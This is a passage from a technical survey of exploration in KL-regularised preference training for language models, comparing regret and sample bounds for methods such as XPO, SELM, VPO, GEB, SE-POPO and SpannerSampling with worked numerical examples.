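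Suppose there are only two responses. The usual one earns 0, and the better one has base probability exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. With β = 0.1 and settings chosen for a million rounds, the estimate for the usual response would fall far enough within a few hundred rounds for the better one to appear. Sampling from the base model would take about 22,000 rounds on average to produce it.

For T larger than K/β², Ji and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than (K/β) · log²T, ignoring smaller factors. They also proved that every algorithm has a worst case in which regret grows at least as fast as (K/β) · log T. For smaller T, the penalty has little effect and regret is roughly √(KT), as in ordinary bandit problems. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, regret grew with the square root of time without the penalty and more slowly with it.

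The factor K is a serious obstacle for language models. With a million unrelated responses and β = 0.1, the logarithmic guarantee applies only after 100 million rounds. Every untried response gets the same estimate, so the bonus does not favour one over another, and the base model's probabilities still determine which comes up first. To do better, an algorithm needs a reward model that can generalise from seen to unseen responses. Xie and colleagues' method relies on this kind of generalisation.

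### Low regret can hide a large loss of reward

A policy can be optimal under the regularised objective and still earn little reward. In the one-in-ten-million example with β = 0.1, the best regularised policy writes the good response only 0.2 percent of the time. Over a million rounds it has zero regularised regret but earns about 2,200 points, while a policy that always wrote the response would earn a million. Ji and colleagues note more generally that logarithmic regularised regret does not guarantee optimal ordinary regret. The difference is greatest when β is large, because the objective then keeps the policy close to the base model.

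Lowering β to 0.05 recovers nearly all of the lost reward in this example, because the best policy now writes the good response 98 percent of the time. But the factor in the greedy bound rises from about 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹⁹. The guarantee for greedy sampling is therefore strongest when the best policy is close to the base model and there is least to discover.

Whether the lost reward matters depends on why the penalty is there. If the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the base model writes, a high estimated reward for a very rare response may be wrong, and giving up some apparent reward is sensible. This argument is weaker for a proof that a formal checker has verified, because the reward is reliable even if the base model rarely writes proofs like it. A low regularised regret is good evidence of successful exploration only if β was small enough that missing the responses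 of interest would have noticeably raised the regret.

### Other penalties change which responses are worth finding

KL is one member of a family called f-divergences, which penalise the ratio between the policy's probability and the base model's in different ways. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u log u. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends the logarithmic regret bound to many other choices of f, using an optimistic algorithm. The best policy becomes

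π*(y) = π_ref(y) · h((r(y) − λ)/β)

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof requires that the slope of f has no finite value at zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability. It therefore excludes total variation distance and the plain chi-squared penalty.

The paper studies a mixture of KL and chi-squared, f(u) = u log u + (u − 1)², and also forward KL, f(u) = −log u. Forward KL averages over the base model's responses, so it mainly penalises a policy for giving up responses that the base model often writes. Applying the formula to the same example with β = 0.1 gives very different best policies:

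| Penalty | Best probability if the base probability is 0.00001 | Best probability if the base probability is 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 18% | 0.2% |
| KL plus chi-squared | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| Forward KL | 90% | 90% |

With the mixed penalty, training can raise a response's probability to at most 1 + R_max/(2β) times its base probability. That limit is 6 in this example, compared with about 22,000 for the usual KL penalty. Forward KL has no limit that holds for every base probability, so even an extremely rare response can be worth finding.

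The regret bound contains a constant that depends on f. It equals 1 for the usual KL penalty and is below 1 for the mixed penalty. For forward KL, the definition makes it at least as large as the greatest ratio between the best policy's probabilities and the base model's, which is 90,000 or 9 million in the two cases above. The mixed penalty gets a better bound partly because its best policy stays closer to the base model. The mixed penalty also produced smaller regret than the usual KL penalty in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*'s simulations, but each regret is relative to the best policy under its own penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty earns more reward.

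Greedy sampling again performed competitively in those simulations, which had only ten fixed actions. The paper does not prove a regret bound for greedy sampling under these other penalties, but it analyses an alternative to optimism, a method that favours responses whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimate changed. Under the usual KL penalty, this method's main sampling rule is the same as sampling from the current policy, which may help explain why greedy sampling works well there.

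### Errors in the estimated reward

In practice the policy maximises an estimated reward, and the exponential weighting that makes good responses more likely does the same for responses that the reward model overrates. If nobody has compared a response with another, its estimate comes entirely from generalisation. An estimate that is too high by e multiplies the response's odds relative to a correctly scored one by an extra exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.5 increases the odds 148-fold, and an overestimate of 1 increases them about 22,000-fold. Learned reward models often have no upper limit on their scores, so the errors can be larger still.

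The greatest danger is an error shared by many responses. Suppose the base model writes confident but empty answers to some prompt 0.1 percent of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 when they should score 0, like everything else. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the estimated objective writes them 96 percent of the time. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* describes this failure in offline training, where the policy moves into regions with little data and achieves high estimated reward but worse real performance.

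Online training can correct such an overestimate because the policy soon writes the overrated answers and the judge compares them with others, provided the judge doesn't overrate them too. An underestimate is harder to correct because the policy writes the response less often, so the judge rarely evaluates it. Optimistic exploration relies on new comparisons to correct its overestimates, so in offline training, which collects none, an optimistic estimate of an unseen response can remain wrong.

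The mixed penalty limits this damage. At β = 0.1, it would let the empty answers rise from 0.1 percent to at most 0.6 percent. But it would also hold a class of excellent responses that starts at 0.1 percent to at most 0.6 percent, even if the reward model scored every one of them correctly.

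## Do optimistic training objectives reach responses the base model rarely writes?

An exploratory bonus changes the policy that writes the next candidate pool, so it can in principle make a response common before anyone has seen it. The method with the strongest proof is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds one term to an existing training objective. Under certain assumptions, the number of labels it needs doesn't grow as the good response gets rarer. The evidence that such bonuses uncover rare responses in real language models is much weaker.

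### How XPO changes direct preference optimisation

XPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of that formula gives

β · log[π*_β(y) / π_ref(y)] = r(y) − β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the left-hand side ranks responses exactly as the reward does. DPO therefore treats β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward implied by whatever policy it is training. If y₊ beat y₋ in a comparison, the loss is

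−log σ(β · log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability. Training reduces the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser.

For each comparison, XPO adds the term α · log π(ỹ) to the loss, where ỹ is a response drawn from the base model and α sets the strength of the optimism. Training minimises the loss, so this term lowers the policy's probability of writing what the base model usually writes. Probabilities sum to one, so the policy must write other responses more often.

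Xie and colleagues explain why this counts as optimism. By the formula above, β · log Z, the best achievable value of the regularised objective, equals r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. If the usual responses have a known reward, a policy that rarely writes them implies that this best value is high and that a better response exists. Either the policy then finds that response, or new comparisons show that the implied reward was too high.

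Averaged over the base model's responses, XPO's bonus equals the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), plus a constant. In the previous section, this divergence was a penalty on policies that assign low probability to the base model's common responses. XPO's bonus rewards those policies instead.

The bonus makes familiar responses less likely but doesn't specify which responses should replace them. Suppose the base model writes a few familiar kinds of answer 98 percent of the time, and the bonus halves their share. If training could adjust every response separately and changed nothing else, all the remaining responses would become 25.5 times as probable. An excellent answer with probability 0.0001 would rise to about 0.0026, but so would a nonsensical answer that started at 0.0001. To favour the excellent answer, the model has to generalise from comparisons it has already seen.

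The bonus also does little at first when training moves in small steps from the base model. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is at its minimum when the two policies are the same, so its slope there is zero and the bonus gives the policy no push on average. It takes effect only after the comparisons have moved the policy, and then it tends to push the policy further in the same direction.

### A worst case for passive exploration

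Xie and colleagues derive their lower bound for Online DPO from a problem with two responses, a and b, which earn rewards of 1 and 0.5. The base model writes a with probability exp(−1/(8β)), or about 1 in 268,000 at β = 0.01. As long as both of the policy's draws are b, the comparison provides no information, because the implied rewards cancel and the loss is log 2 under every policy.

The proof breaks this tie by leaving the policy at the base model. Training by small steps would also leave it there, since the gradient of the loss is zero. After 134,000 rounds, the chance that the response a has still not appeared is about 37 percent. Until it appears, the policy stays at least 0.125 points below the best regularised score.

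In the proof, the learner chooses between only two policies, the base model and the best regularised policy, which fit the comparisons equally well. XPO's objective also includes the term α · log π(b), which is much lower for the best policy because that policy almost never writes b. If XPO minimises its objective exactly, it switches to the best policy after the first round and writes response a in the second.

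This example makes XPO's task very easy, because the only alternative to the base model is a policy that writes the right answer. If the learner also had to consider a million other policies, each always writing a different unseen response, XPO might have to try a large share of them before it reached the right answer.

Foster and colleagues state the lower bound in a more general form. For some problems, the number of labels that Online DPO needs is at least proportional to

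min{C_cov(π*_β), exp(R_max/β)}

The coverage coefficient C_cov of the best regularised policy is at most exp(R_max/β). In the two-response problem, C_cov is about 268,000, while exp(R_max/β) is e¹⁰⁰. The coverage coefficient therefore determines how much work exploration takes, and the exponential is only an upper limit on that work at a given β.

### XPO's guarantee and its assumptions

With a suitable α, Xie and colleagues proved that after T comparisons XPO's shortfall in the regularised objective is, with high probability, at most a constant times

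(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_Π · log(|Π| · T/δ) · log²T / T)

Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| is the number of policies in it, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. V_max limits how far these policies can depart from the base model. For every response, the logarithm of the ratio of a policy's probability to the base model's lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β. To bring the shortfall below ε, XPO needs a number of labels roughly proportional to C_Π · log|Π| / ε², with no term that grows like exp(1/β).

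C_Π, the coverability of the set of policies, is the smallest number C for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the set gives it. Unlike with the coverage coefficient, that distribution doesn't have to be the base model. If only two responses are possible, a distribution that picks each half the time shows that C_Π is at most 2, however rarely the base model writes one of them. For a million policies that each always write a different response, C_Π is a million. XPO depends on how much the candidate policies can differ instead of on the base model.

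Foster and colleagues give a simpler version for models in which d numbers describe each response and the reward is a weighted sum of them. XPO then needs on the order of d²/ε² labels. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 times some constant, even if the good response has a probability of one in a billion. The learner can work out the weights from a few well-chosen comparisons and use them to estimate the reward of a response that nobody has judged. This advantage disappears if a good response has qualities that no judged response shares.

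The proof also assumes that Π contains the best regularised policy and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. XPO must minimise its objective exactly in every round. The bonus makes that objective non-convex, and nobody knows a generally efficient way to minimise it. XPO must also keep all T + 1 policies and return the best, which Xie and colleagues suggest picking with validation data.

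Their small experiment departed from the theory in several ways. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with large batches of comparisons. The algorithm in the theorem draws one response from the current policy and the other from the base model, but in the experiment they drew both from the current policy. The weight α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second, and zero in the third.

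After the third round, XPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. The same training without the bonus reached 27.3 percent. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the rates were 27.2 percent with the bonus and 24.9 percent without it. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so these gains could be noise. They also didn't measure whether XPO found responses that the base model almost never writes.

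### How SELM and VPO differ

Two similar methods appeared in the same week as XPO: Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) and Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO). Both start from the idea of choosing a reward function that fits the comparisons and also promises a high score under the regularised objective. In symbols, they add a multiple of

max_π J_β(π) = β · log Z

to the reward model's training objective. A reward function that gives an unseen response a high score increases Z, and a policy trained on it would then try that response.

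Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the fit unchanged but raises β · log Z by 100. The bonus is informative only if a method fixes a reference point for the rewards, and the two methods choose different ones.

According to Li and colleagues, SELM subtracts the average reward of the base model's responses, so it favours reward functions under which some policy does much better than the base model. Substituting the implied reward gives the same kind of term as in XPO, one that lowers the log-probability of base-model responses. VPO, by contrast, requires the average reward to be zero under a separate calibration distribution. That distribution isn't available in practice, so VPO uses responses that lost their comparisons instead, but their average reward isn't guaranteed to be zero.

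Xie and colleagues say that SELM was introduced without a guaranteed bound on the number of labels, and that VPO's bound covers only linear models and depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

### The objection in *General Exploratory Bonus*

Li and colleagues argue that β · log Z, used as a bonus without such a reference point, does not encourage exploration at all. They call a bonus optimistic if it pushes up the probability of responses that past policies rarely sampled more strongly than that of frequently sampled ones. Formally, the bonus's derivative with respect to π(y) must fall as the past sampling probability of y rises.

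They then replace the reward by the implied reward, β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Under the usual KL penalty, this gives

β · log Z = β · log Σ_y π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = β · log Σ_y π(y) = β · log 1 = 0

The bonus is zero for every policy, so it can't change which policy training chooses. This substitution discards the constant in the reward. If the constant is instead free to vary, the learner can increase the bonus without limit by raising all rewards equally, which doesn't change the policy either.

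Restricting the rewards to a fixed range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the base model writes its usual response with probability 0.9999 and a rare one with probability 0.0001, β is 0.1, and only the usual response has appeared in comparisons. Every assignment of rewards between 0 and 1 then fits the data equally well, so the bonus alone decides among them:

| Assumed reward of the usual response | Assumed reward of the rare response | Bonus β · log Z | Bonus after subtracting the base model's average reward |
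|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |

Without a reference point, the bonus is largest when the usual response has a high reward. SELM subtracts a reference point, so the bonus is largest when the rare response is much better than the usual one, and the resulting policy writes the rare response 69 percent of the time. The objection to the formula without the subtraction is therefore correct, but the subtraction removes the problem in this example.

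Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that existing bonuses bias exploration towards the base model's common responses under KL regularisation. This goes slightly further than their proof, which, for the usual KL penalty, shows only that the bare bonus has no effect.

The bias does arise under other penalties. Li and colleagues study a family of divergences that includes the usual KL, forward KL and the Hellinger distance. For forward KL, the same substitution turns the bonus into the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the base model's responses. This average is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals the base model. Apart from a scale factor, it is the negative of XPO's bonus. For the Hellinger distance, the bonus is the average of √(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is also largest when the policy equals the base model.

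### Do these arguments apply to the methods people use?

They apply to the shared formula but not to the practical versions of XPO, SELM and VPO, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues propose a broader family of bonuses, called GEB, and prove that its members satisfy their definition of optimism under certain conditions. They then show that the terms used by XPO, SELM and VPO all belong to this family.

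XPO's bonus is the negative average of log π(y) over base-model responses, and its derivative with respect to π(y) is −π_ref(y)/π(y). Of two responses with equal current probability, the bonus pushes down harder on the one the base model writes more often, as the definition requires. XPO's label bound is a theorem about this practical term, so the failure of β · log Z doesn't undermine it.

Li and colleagues add that these approximations can't extend beyond the usual KL penalty. For SELM, they argue that the remaining terms no longer cancel, but the bonus can still favour exploration without that cancellation. SELM subtracts the base model's average reward, so the base model scores exactly zero in the maximisation under any divergence penalty. The maximum is therefore never negative, and it is zero when all responses have equal rewards, because the best policy is then the base model. This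 means the subtraction also removes the pull towards the base model under other penalties, although the result may not satisfy Li and colleagues' derivative condition for every response.

A more serious weakness is that the definition uses the combined distribution of all the policies that have supplied comparisons so far, but Li and colleagues replace it with the base model's distribution. The substitution is exact in the first round, when the base model writes every response. Suppose that by the second round the policy writes a kind of response 10 percent of the time, though the base model wrote it once in 10,000. A batch of 40,000 responses would then contain about 4,000 examples of it. The judge would have plenty of evidence about it, but it would still qualify as rare under the substituted condition.

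Rarity is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Random strings of characters are extremely rare under the base model, yet a reward model may correctly predict that people will dislike them. Rarity also doesn't measure how promising an unseen response is, so that information has to come from the comparisons and the model's ability to generalise.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often similar responses have appeared in the collected data. Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so counting exact strings would be useless. The method instead assigns a random +1 or −1 to a response each time it occurs, and trains a small network to predict these values from the language model's hidden states. If a response has occurred m times, the best prediction is the average of its m values, and the square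 of that average is 1/m in expectation. The squared prediction is therefore about 1 for a response seen once and about 0.01 for one seen 100 times. The exploration bonus is roughly proportional to the square root of this estimate, so it is about ten times smaller for the second response.

This avoids treating the base model as a record of everything sampled so far. But the bonus still can't have much effect on a response until the policy has some chance of writing it. In each round, Bai and colleagues also rank the new response alongside two from an existing preference dataset, so their method doesn't rely only on the model's own candidates.

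### What GEB changed in experiments

Li and colleagues tested three versions of GEB, all of which become smaller as the policy's probability of a response rises. In the simplest version, the bonus under the usual KL penalty is −π(y), averaged over responses from the base model. They trained two models in three rounds and measured how often the results beat the starting model. On held-out prompts, with 64 responses per prompt, the win rates under the usual KL penalty were as follows:

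| Bonus | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| SELM | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| XPO | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| VPO | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 74.3–75.0% | 79.7–81.0% |

For Llama, the three versions gained between 1.2 and 1.9 percentage points over training without a bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, the three versions scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 percent, compared with 25.7 percent without a bonus. These differences are no larger than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues observed in a similar three-round experiment.

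Li and colleagues also tested the bare bonus, which is β · log Z or its equivalent for other divergences. Under the usual KL penalty, it gave the same results as training without a bonus, because the two objectives are identical. Under the Hellinger distance, it lowered Llama's win rate from 71.1 to 68.2 percent and Mistral's from 72.7 to 71.5 percent. Under forward KL, it lowered Mistral's from 51.1 to 47.5 percent but slightly raised Llama's. These results fit their theory fairly well.

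GEB shifted the policy towards responses that the base model was less likely to write, but the variety of wording barely changed. The share of distinct four-word sequences among the sampled responses was 84.2 percent without a bonus and between 84.2 and 84.5 percent with GEB. One version of GEB produced slightly fewer distinct two-word and three-word sequences than ordinary training. This measure could miss a real change, because responses with similar wording can contain different ideas, but the results give little reason to think that the policy had reached a new kind of response.

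Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on responses that lost their comparisons, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred responses, but this may also limit exploration. DPO already lowers the probability of losing responses relative to winning ones, so the bonus partly strengthens the ordinary training signal. If two apologies are compared, the bonus further lowers the probability of the losing one but not the winning one, even though both are typical of the base model.

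### Better results on harder mathematics

The gains were larger in a second experiment. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, could solve within two samples at temperature 0.6. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and then tested the trained models on three other sets of problems. The pass@16 scores were as follows:

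| Test set | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |
| Average | 56.9% | 61.9–62.8% |

All three versions outperformed DPO on all three sets, a more consistent result than on chat. The AIME gain amounts to fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems, so most of the evidence comes from the larger sets.

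Two failed attempts are weak evidence that the base model rarely solves a problem. A problem it solves 30 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of passing the filter, even though sixteen samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. A problem it solves 0.01 percent of the time would almost always pass too. The 12,000 problems may therefore include many that the base model solves fairly often and many that it almost never solves.

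The source of the correct training responses also matters, but Li and colleagues don't give it in their main account of the experiment. If the base model or a later policy sampled them, a finite number of draws was enough to find them, and the bonus helped the policy learn from them. If a person or another model wrote them, the candidate pool included outside responses, and the experiment doesn't test how far a model can explore on its own. In either case, every training pair already contained a correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about how training would find the first one.

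These figures compare GEB with DPO, which can reduce variety by concentrating on fewer solutions. A higher pass@16 could mean that GEB preserved more of what the base model could already do. Distinguishing this from an expansion in the range of solutions the model can reach would require many more samples from the base model on the test problems.

### When the judge's choice is almost certain

Even if both responses are always available, training can require many preference labels for a different reason. XPO's bound on the shortfall contains exp(2R_max), so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows like exp(4R_max). This factor is about 55 when R_max = 1, but about 485 million when R_max = 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of five points means that the better response wins 99.3 percent of the time, which can easily happen when one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

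The term exp(R_max/β) reflects how hard it is to find a response that the base model rarely writes, whereas exp(R_max) reflects how little one learns from a comparison with an obvious winner. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the first term is about 22,000 and the second is about 2.7. Lowering β increases only the first term.

Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the judge compares each with a poor response whose reward is 0. The better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the other about once in 8,100. After 100,000 comparisons each, they would lose about 5 and 12 times, which is barely enough to rank them. If the judge compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 73 percent of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to rank them.

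*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential dependence on R_max to XPO's practice of always comparing the current policy with the base model. As training improves the policy, it wins nearly every comparison, so the judge's choices provide little information about which of the policy's responses are best. Xie and colleagues considered the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and Bai and colleagues' guarantee contains a similar factor.

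Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. Within an interval, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed sampler. At the end of the interval, the policy that training has produced becomes the next sampler. The proof uses the following inequality, in which y* is the best response, y comes from the current policy and y′ comes from the sampler:

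r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

This inequality holds whenever y is at most one point better than y′. With R_max = 10, a difference of 0.001 in win probability then implies a reward difference of at most 0.2. If y is more than one point better, the inequality may fail, but the policy has improved on its opponent. Since all rewards lie within a range of R_max points, the sampler can make only about R_max improvements of this size. Chen and colleagues prove that the total number of labels grows polynomially with R_max instead of exponentially.

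SE-POPO also differs from XPO in its bonus, which favours policies with a high estimated probability of beating the sampler rather than policies that imply a high achievable reward. This probability can't exceed 1, so once a response is almost certain to win, raising its estimated reward further adds very little to the bonus.

The theory gives a reason to avoid the common practice of drawing both responses from the constantly changing policy. Xie and colleagues say that this practice can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the base model has good coverage. XPO avoids an exponential dependence on 1/β by drawing the second response from a fixed policy, and SE-POPO avoids an exponential dependence on R_max by replacing that policy from time to time.

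## What does poor coverage cost, and can any algorithm avoid the cost?

XPO's guarantee limits how many labels it needs, but not how many responses the model has to generate or how much computation the training takes. Foster and colleagues proved that in the worst case a learner must generate about as many responses as the base model's coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by β, even if it needs very few labels. They also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs the same number of labels regardless of coverage and generates a number of responses that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient.

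### The sampling-oracle framework

The results concern linear softmax policies. A fixed function φ turns each prompt and response into d numbers, called features, and a list of d weights, θ, defines a policy:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

Here ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If all the weights are zero, the policy is the base model. If the true reward is ⟨θ*, φ⟩, then π_θ* is the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. A language model has roughly this form if training changes only its last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that training a whole network can behave similarly, but their theorems don't depend on it.

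The learner starts without knowing the features or the base model's probabilities. It learns about responses by querying a sampling oracle, which represents running the model. With the weak oracle, the learner submits a prompt and receives one response from the base model, along with that response's features. With the strong oracle, it also submits weights θ and receives a response from π_θ. In both cases, the learner sees a response's features only when the oracle returns that response.

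Foster and colleagues count requests for a reward (T_data) separately from oracle queries (T_comp). Every query takes some computation, so a minimum number of queries also implies a minimum running time. Online DPO draws two responses per round and gets feedback on both, so its two counts are equal. To reduce reward requests, an algorithm has to draw many responses and request rewards for only a few.

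The strong oracle may be unrealistic for a language model. Reweighting whole responses can produce a distribution that no simple next-token rule reproduces, so there may be no efficient way to sample from it. The lower bound holds even for learners that use the strong oracle, so it covers more algorithms. SpannerSampling uses only the weak oracle.

### A lower bound on samples

Theorem 2.1 in their paper concerns algorithms that work on every problem of a certain kind. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient is at most C, and there are at most Y possible responses. Suppose an algorithm always has at least a 75 percent chance of coming within 0.25 points of the best regularised score. Then it must either request at least Y/8 rewards or draw at least a constant times

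min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

samples. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so requesting Y/8 rewards is hopeless for ordinary text. If d is at least 1/β³, the first term is never the smallest, and the minimum depends only on C and β.

Foster and colleagues summarise the bound as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R_max/β), but the exponent in the theorem is half as large, R_max/(2β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the theorem gives a limit of about 22,000, while the summary gives about 485 million. Both limits grow exponentially as β shrinks, but the difference matters at values of β that people use.

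The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response, which earns a reward of 1. The base model writes this response with a small probability p and otherwise writes a null response, which earns 0. All other responses also earn 0, and the base model never writes them. The hidden response has a feature vector θ* of length 1 that points in a random direction, and every other response has a feature vector of zero.

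If β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and p = exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, the best policy writes the hidden response more than 99.9 percent of the time and has a regularised score of about 0.5. A learner that has seen only null responses and zero rewards has almost no information about which response is hidden. The policy it returns will give that response very little probability on average, so it will score close to 0 or below.

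The learner could request rewards for responses it makes up, but it would have to try a large share of all possible responses. It could draw from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about 22,000 draws on average. With the strong oracle, it could also look for weights θ that make the hidden response more likely. Policy π_θ multiplies the odds of the hidden response by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), so a policy with ⟨θ, θ*⟩ = 0.5 would write it about half the time.

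Finding such weights is hard because two random directions in 8,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a random guess θ, |⟨θ, θ*⟩| is typically about 0.011, which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.25. The chance that ⟨θ, θ*⟩ exceeds β is at most exp(−β²d/2), which is again 1 in 22,000, and a null response doesn't show which direction would be better. Searching the weights is therefore no more efficient than sampling from the base model.

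The condition on d is needed only because of the strong oracle. A learner with the weak oracle can't change the weights of the policy it samples from, so each draw has probability p of being the hidden response, however many features there are.

This is a worst case in which the hidden response has nothing in common with any other. Real responses usually share some features. For example, a partly correct proof may resemble a complete one, so rewarding the first may help a learner find the second. The theorem shows that no algorithm is efficient on every problem with poor coverage, but it doesn't give the number of samples that a particular language model needs on a particular task.

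Real models also provide more information than the oracle does, because anyone running an open model can read the probability of every possible next token. Foster and colleagues note that similar lower bounds may be harder to prove for a learner that sees the log-probabilities of responses, since these can contain more information than features.

### Where XPO does its searching

XPO needs a number of labels that doesn't depend on coverage, so it might seem to contradict the theorem. The hidden-response problem shows why it doesn't. Suppose every response so far has been null. All weights then fit the data equally well, and XPO's bonus favours those that make the null response least likely. The probability of the null response is

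π_θ(null) = (1 − p) / (1 − p + p · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β))

This is smallest at θ = θ*, so exact minimisation would lead XPO straight to the best policy, as in Xie and colleagues' two-response problem. But computing the formula requires θ*, the features of the hidden response, which the learner can't observe until it has drawn that response. It could estimate π_θ(null) by sampling from π_θ, but for nearly every θ all the samples would be null, so the objective would look flat.

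XPO's label bound assumes exact minimisation of the objective. In this problem, that amounts to finding the hidden response, and the label count doesn't include the work this takes. When coverage is poor, online DPO needs more labels, while XPO may instead need more samples or computation.

### How SpannerSampling works

SpannerSampling separates the search for varied responses from the labelling. In steps 1 and 2, it builds a spanner, which is a small set of examples whose features cover the directions that matter. It then repeats steps 3 to 5 to improve the policy.

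1. Draw two responses to a prompt from the base model and subtract their features: v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).
2. Compute √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is λI plus the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs in the spanner so far. If the result is above a threshold ν, request both rewards and add the pair to the spanner. Otherwise discard the pair unlabelled. Repeat this for many pairs and many prompts.
3. Fit the weights θ by least squares, so that ⟨θ, v⟩ matches the observed differences in reward.
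4. Truncate the fitted reward by setting the estimated difference to zero for any pair whose value of √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is above ν.
5. Draw one response from the base model and another from the policy that the truncated reward defines. Request both rewards, add them to the data and go back to step 3.

The calculation in step 2 is almost the same as the novelty measure that Tuyls and colleagues applied to a model's hidden states, and they cite this work as one of the precedents for their measure. In step 2, each vector is the difference between two responses, because the best regularised policy depends only on differences in reward.

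**Few labels.** Each pair that passes the test multiplies the determinant of Σ by at least 1 + ν². If no difference vector is longer than 2, the determinant after n such pairs is at most (λ + 4n/d)^d. The number of pairs therefore has to satisfy

n · log(1 + ν²) ≤ d · log(1 + 4n/(λd))

The left side grows faster than the right, so n has a maximum. With d = 10, λ = 1 and ν = 0.5, at most 196 pairs can pass, however many the base model writes.

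Suppose the algorithm draws 100,000 pairs for a prompt and almost none of them passes the test for adding a new direction. The base model then has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing such a pair. The best policy can make a response at most C_cov times as probable as the base model does, so if C_cov is 1,000, its responses fall in unexplored directions no more than about 1 percent of the time. A base model with poorer coverage has to write more pairs to give the same assurance, but the extra pairs need labels only if they would add a new direction.

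SpannerSampling truncates its reward estimates by treating an unfamiliar response as no better than the response it is compared with, whereas an optimistic algorithm would give it a high estimated reward. This is safe because the spanner covers most of what the best policy would write. SpannerSampling chooses ν so that, in familiar directions, the estimated difference in reward is wrong by at most about β. Such an error changes exp(r/β) by at most about a factor of e, and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one can be off by a similar factor. For most prompts, the ratio of a response's probability under the truncated policy to its probability under the base model is therefore at most a fixed multiple of C_cov. Without truncation, one bad estimate in a rare direction could make this ratio much larger.

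The algorithm uses rejection sampling to sample from the truncated policy. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). It must first estimate the average of exp(r/β), which takes further draws. The pseudocode sets the rejection threshold at 8e² · C_cov, or about 59 · C_cov. With C_cov = 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of failure, a single response could take up to 2.8 million draws.

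SpannerSampling still needs extra computation after training, because it returns a procedure that runs the base model many times for each new response and keeps one of the results. The algorithm learns to recognise good rare responses, but it doesn't make the base model write them more often. A developer could train a model to imitate the accepted responses, but the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

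### Both costs in numbers

Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, Foster and colleagues prove that SpannerSampling comes within ε of the best regularised score with

labels ≈ (R_max²/β) · d² · log²(1/δ) / min{ε, β}

samples ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · labels²

where δ is the probability of failure. The table uses R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.05 and ten features, and also ignores the factor log²(1/δ). The last column gives the number of base-model draws needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing one response with probability 1/C_cov.

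| Coverage coefficient | Labels | Samples for SpannerSampling | Draws to see one such response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3,000 |
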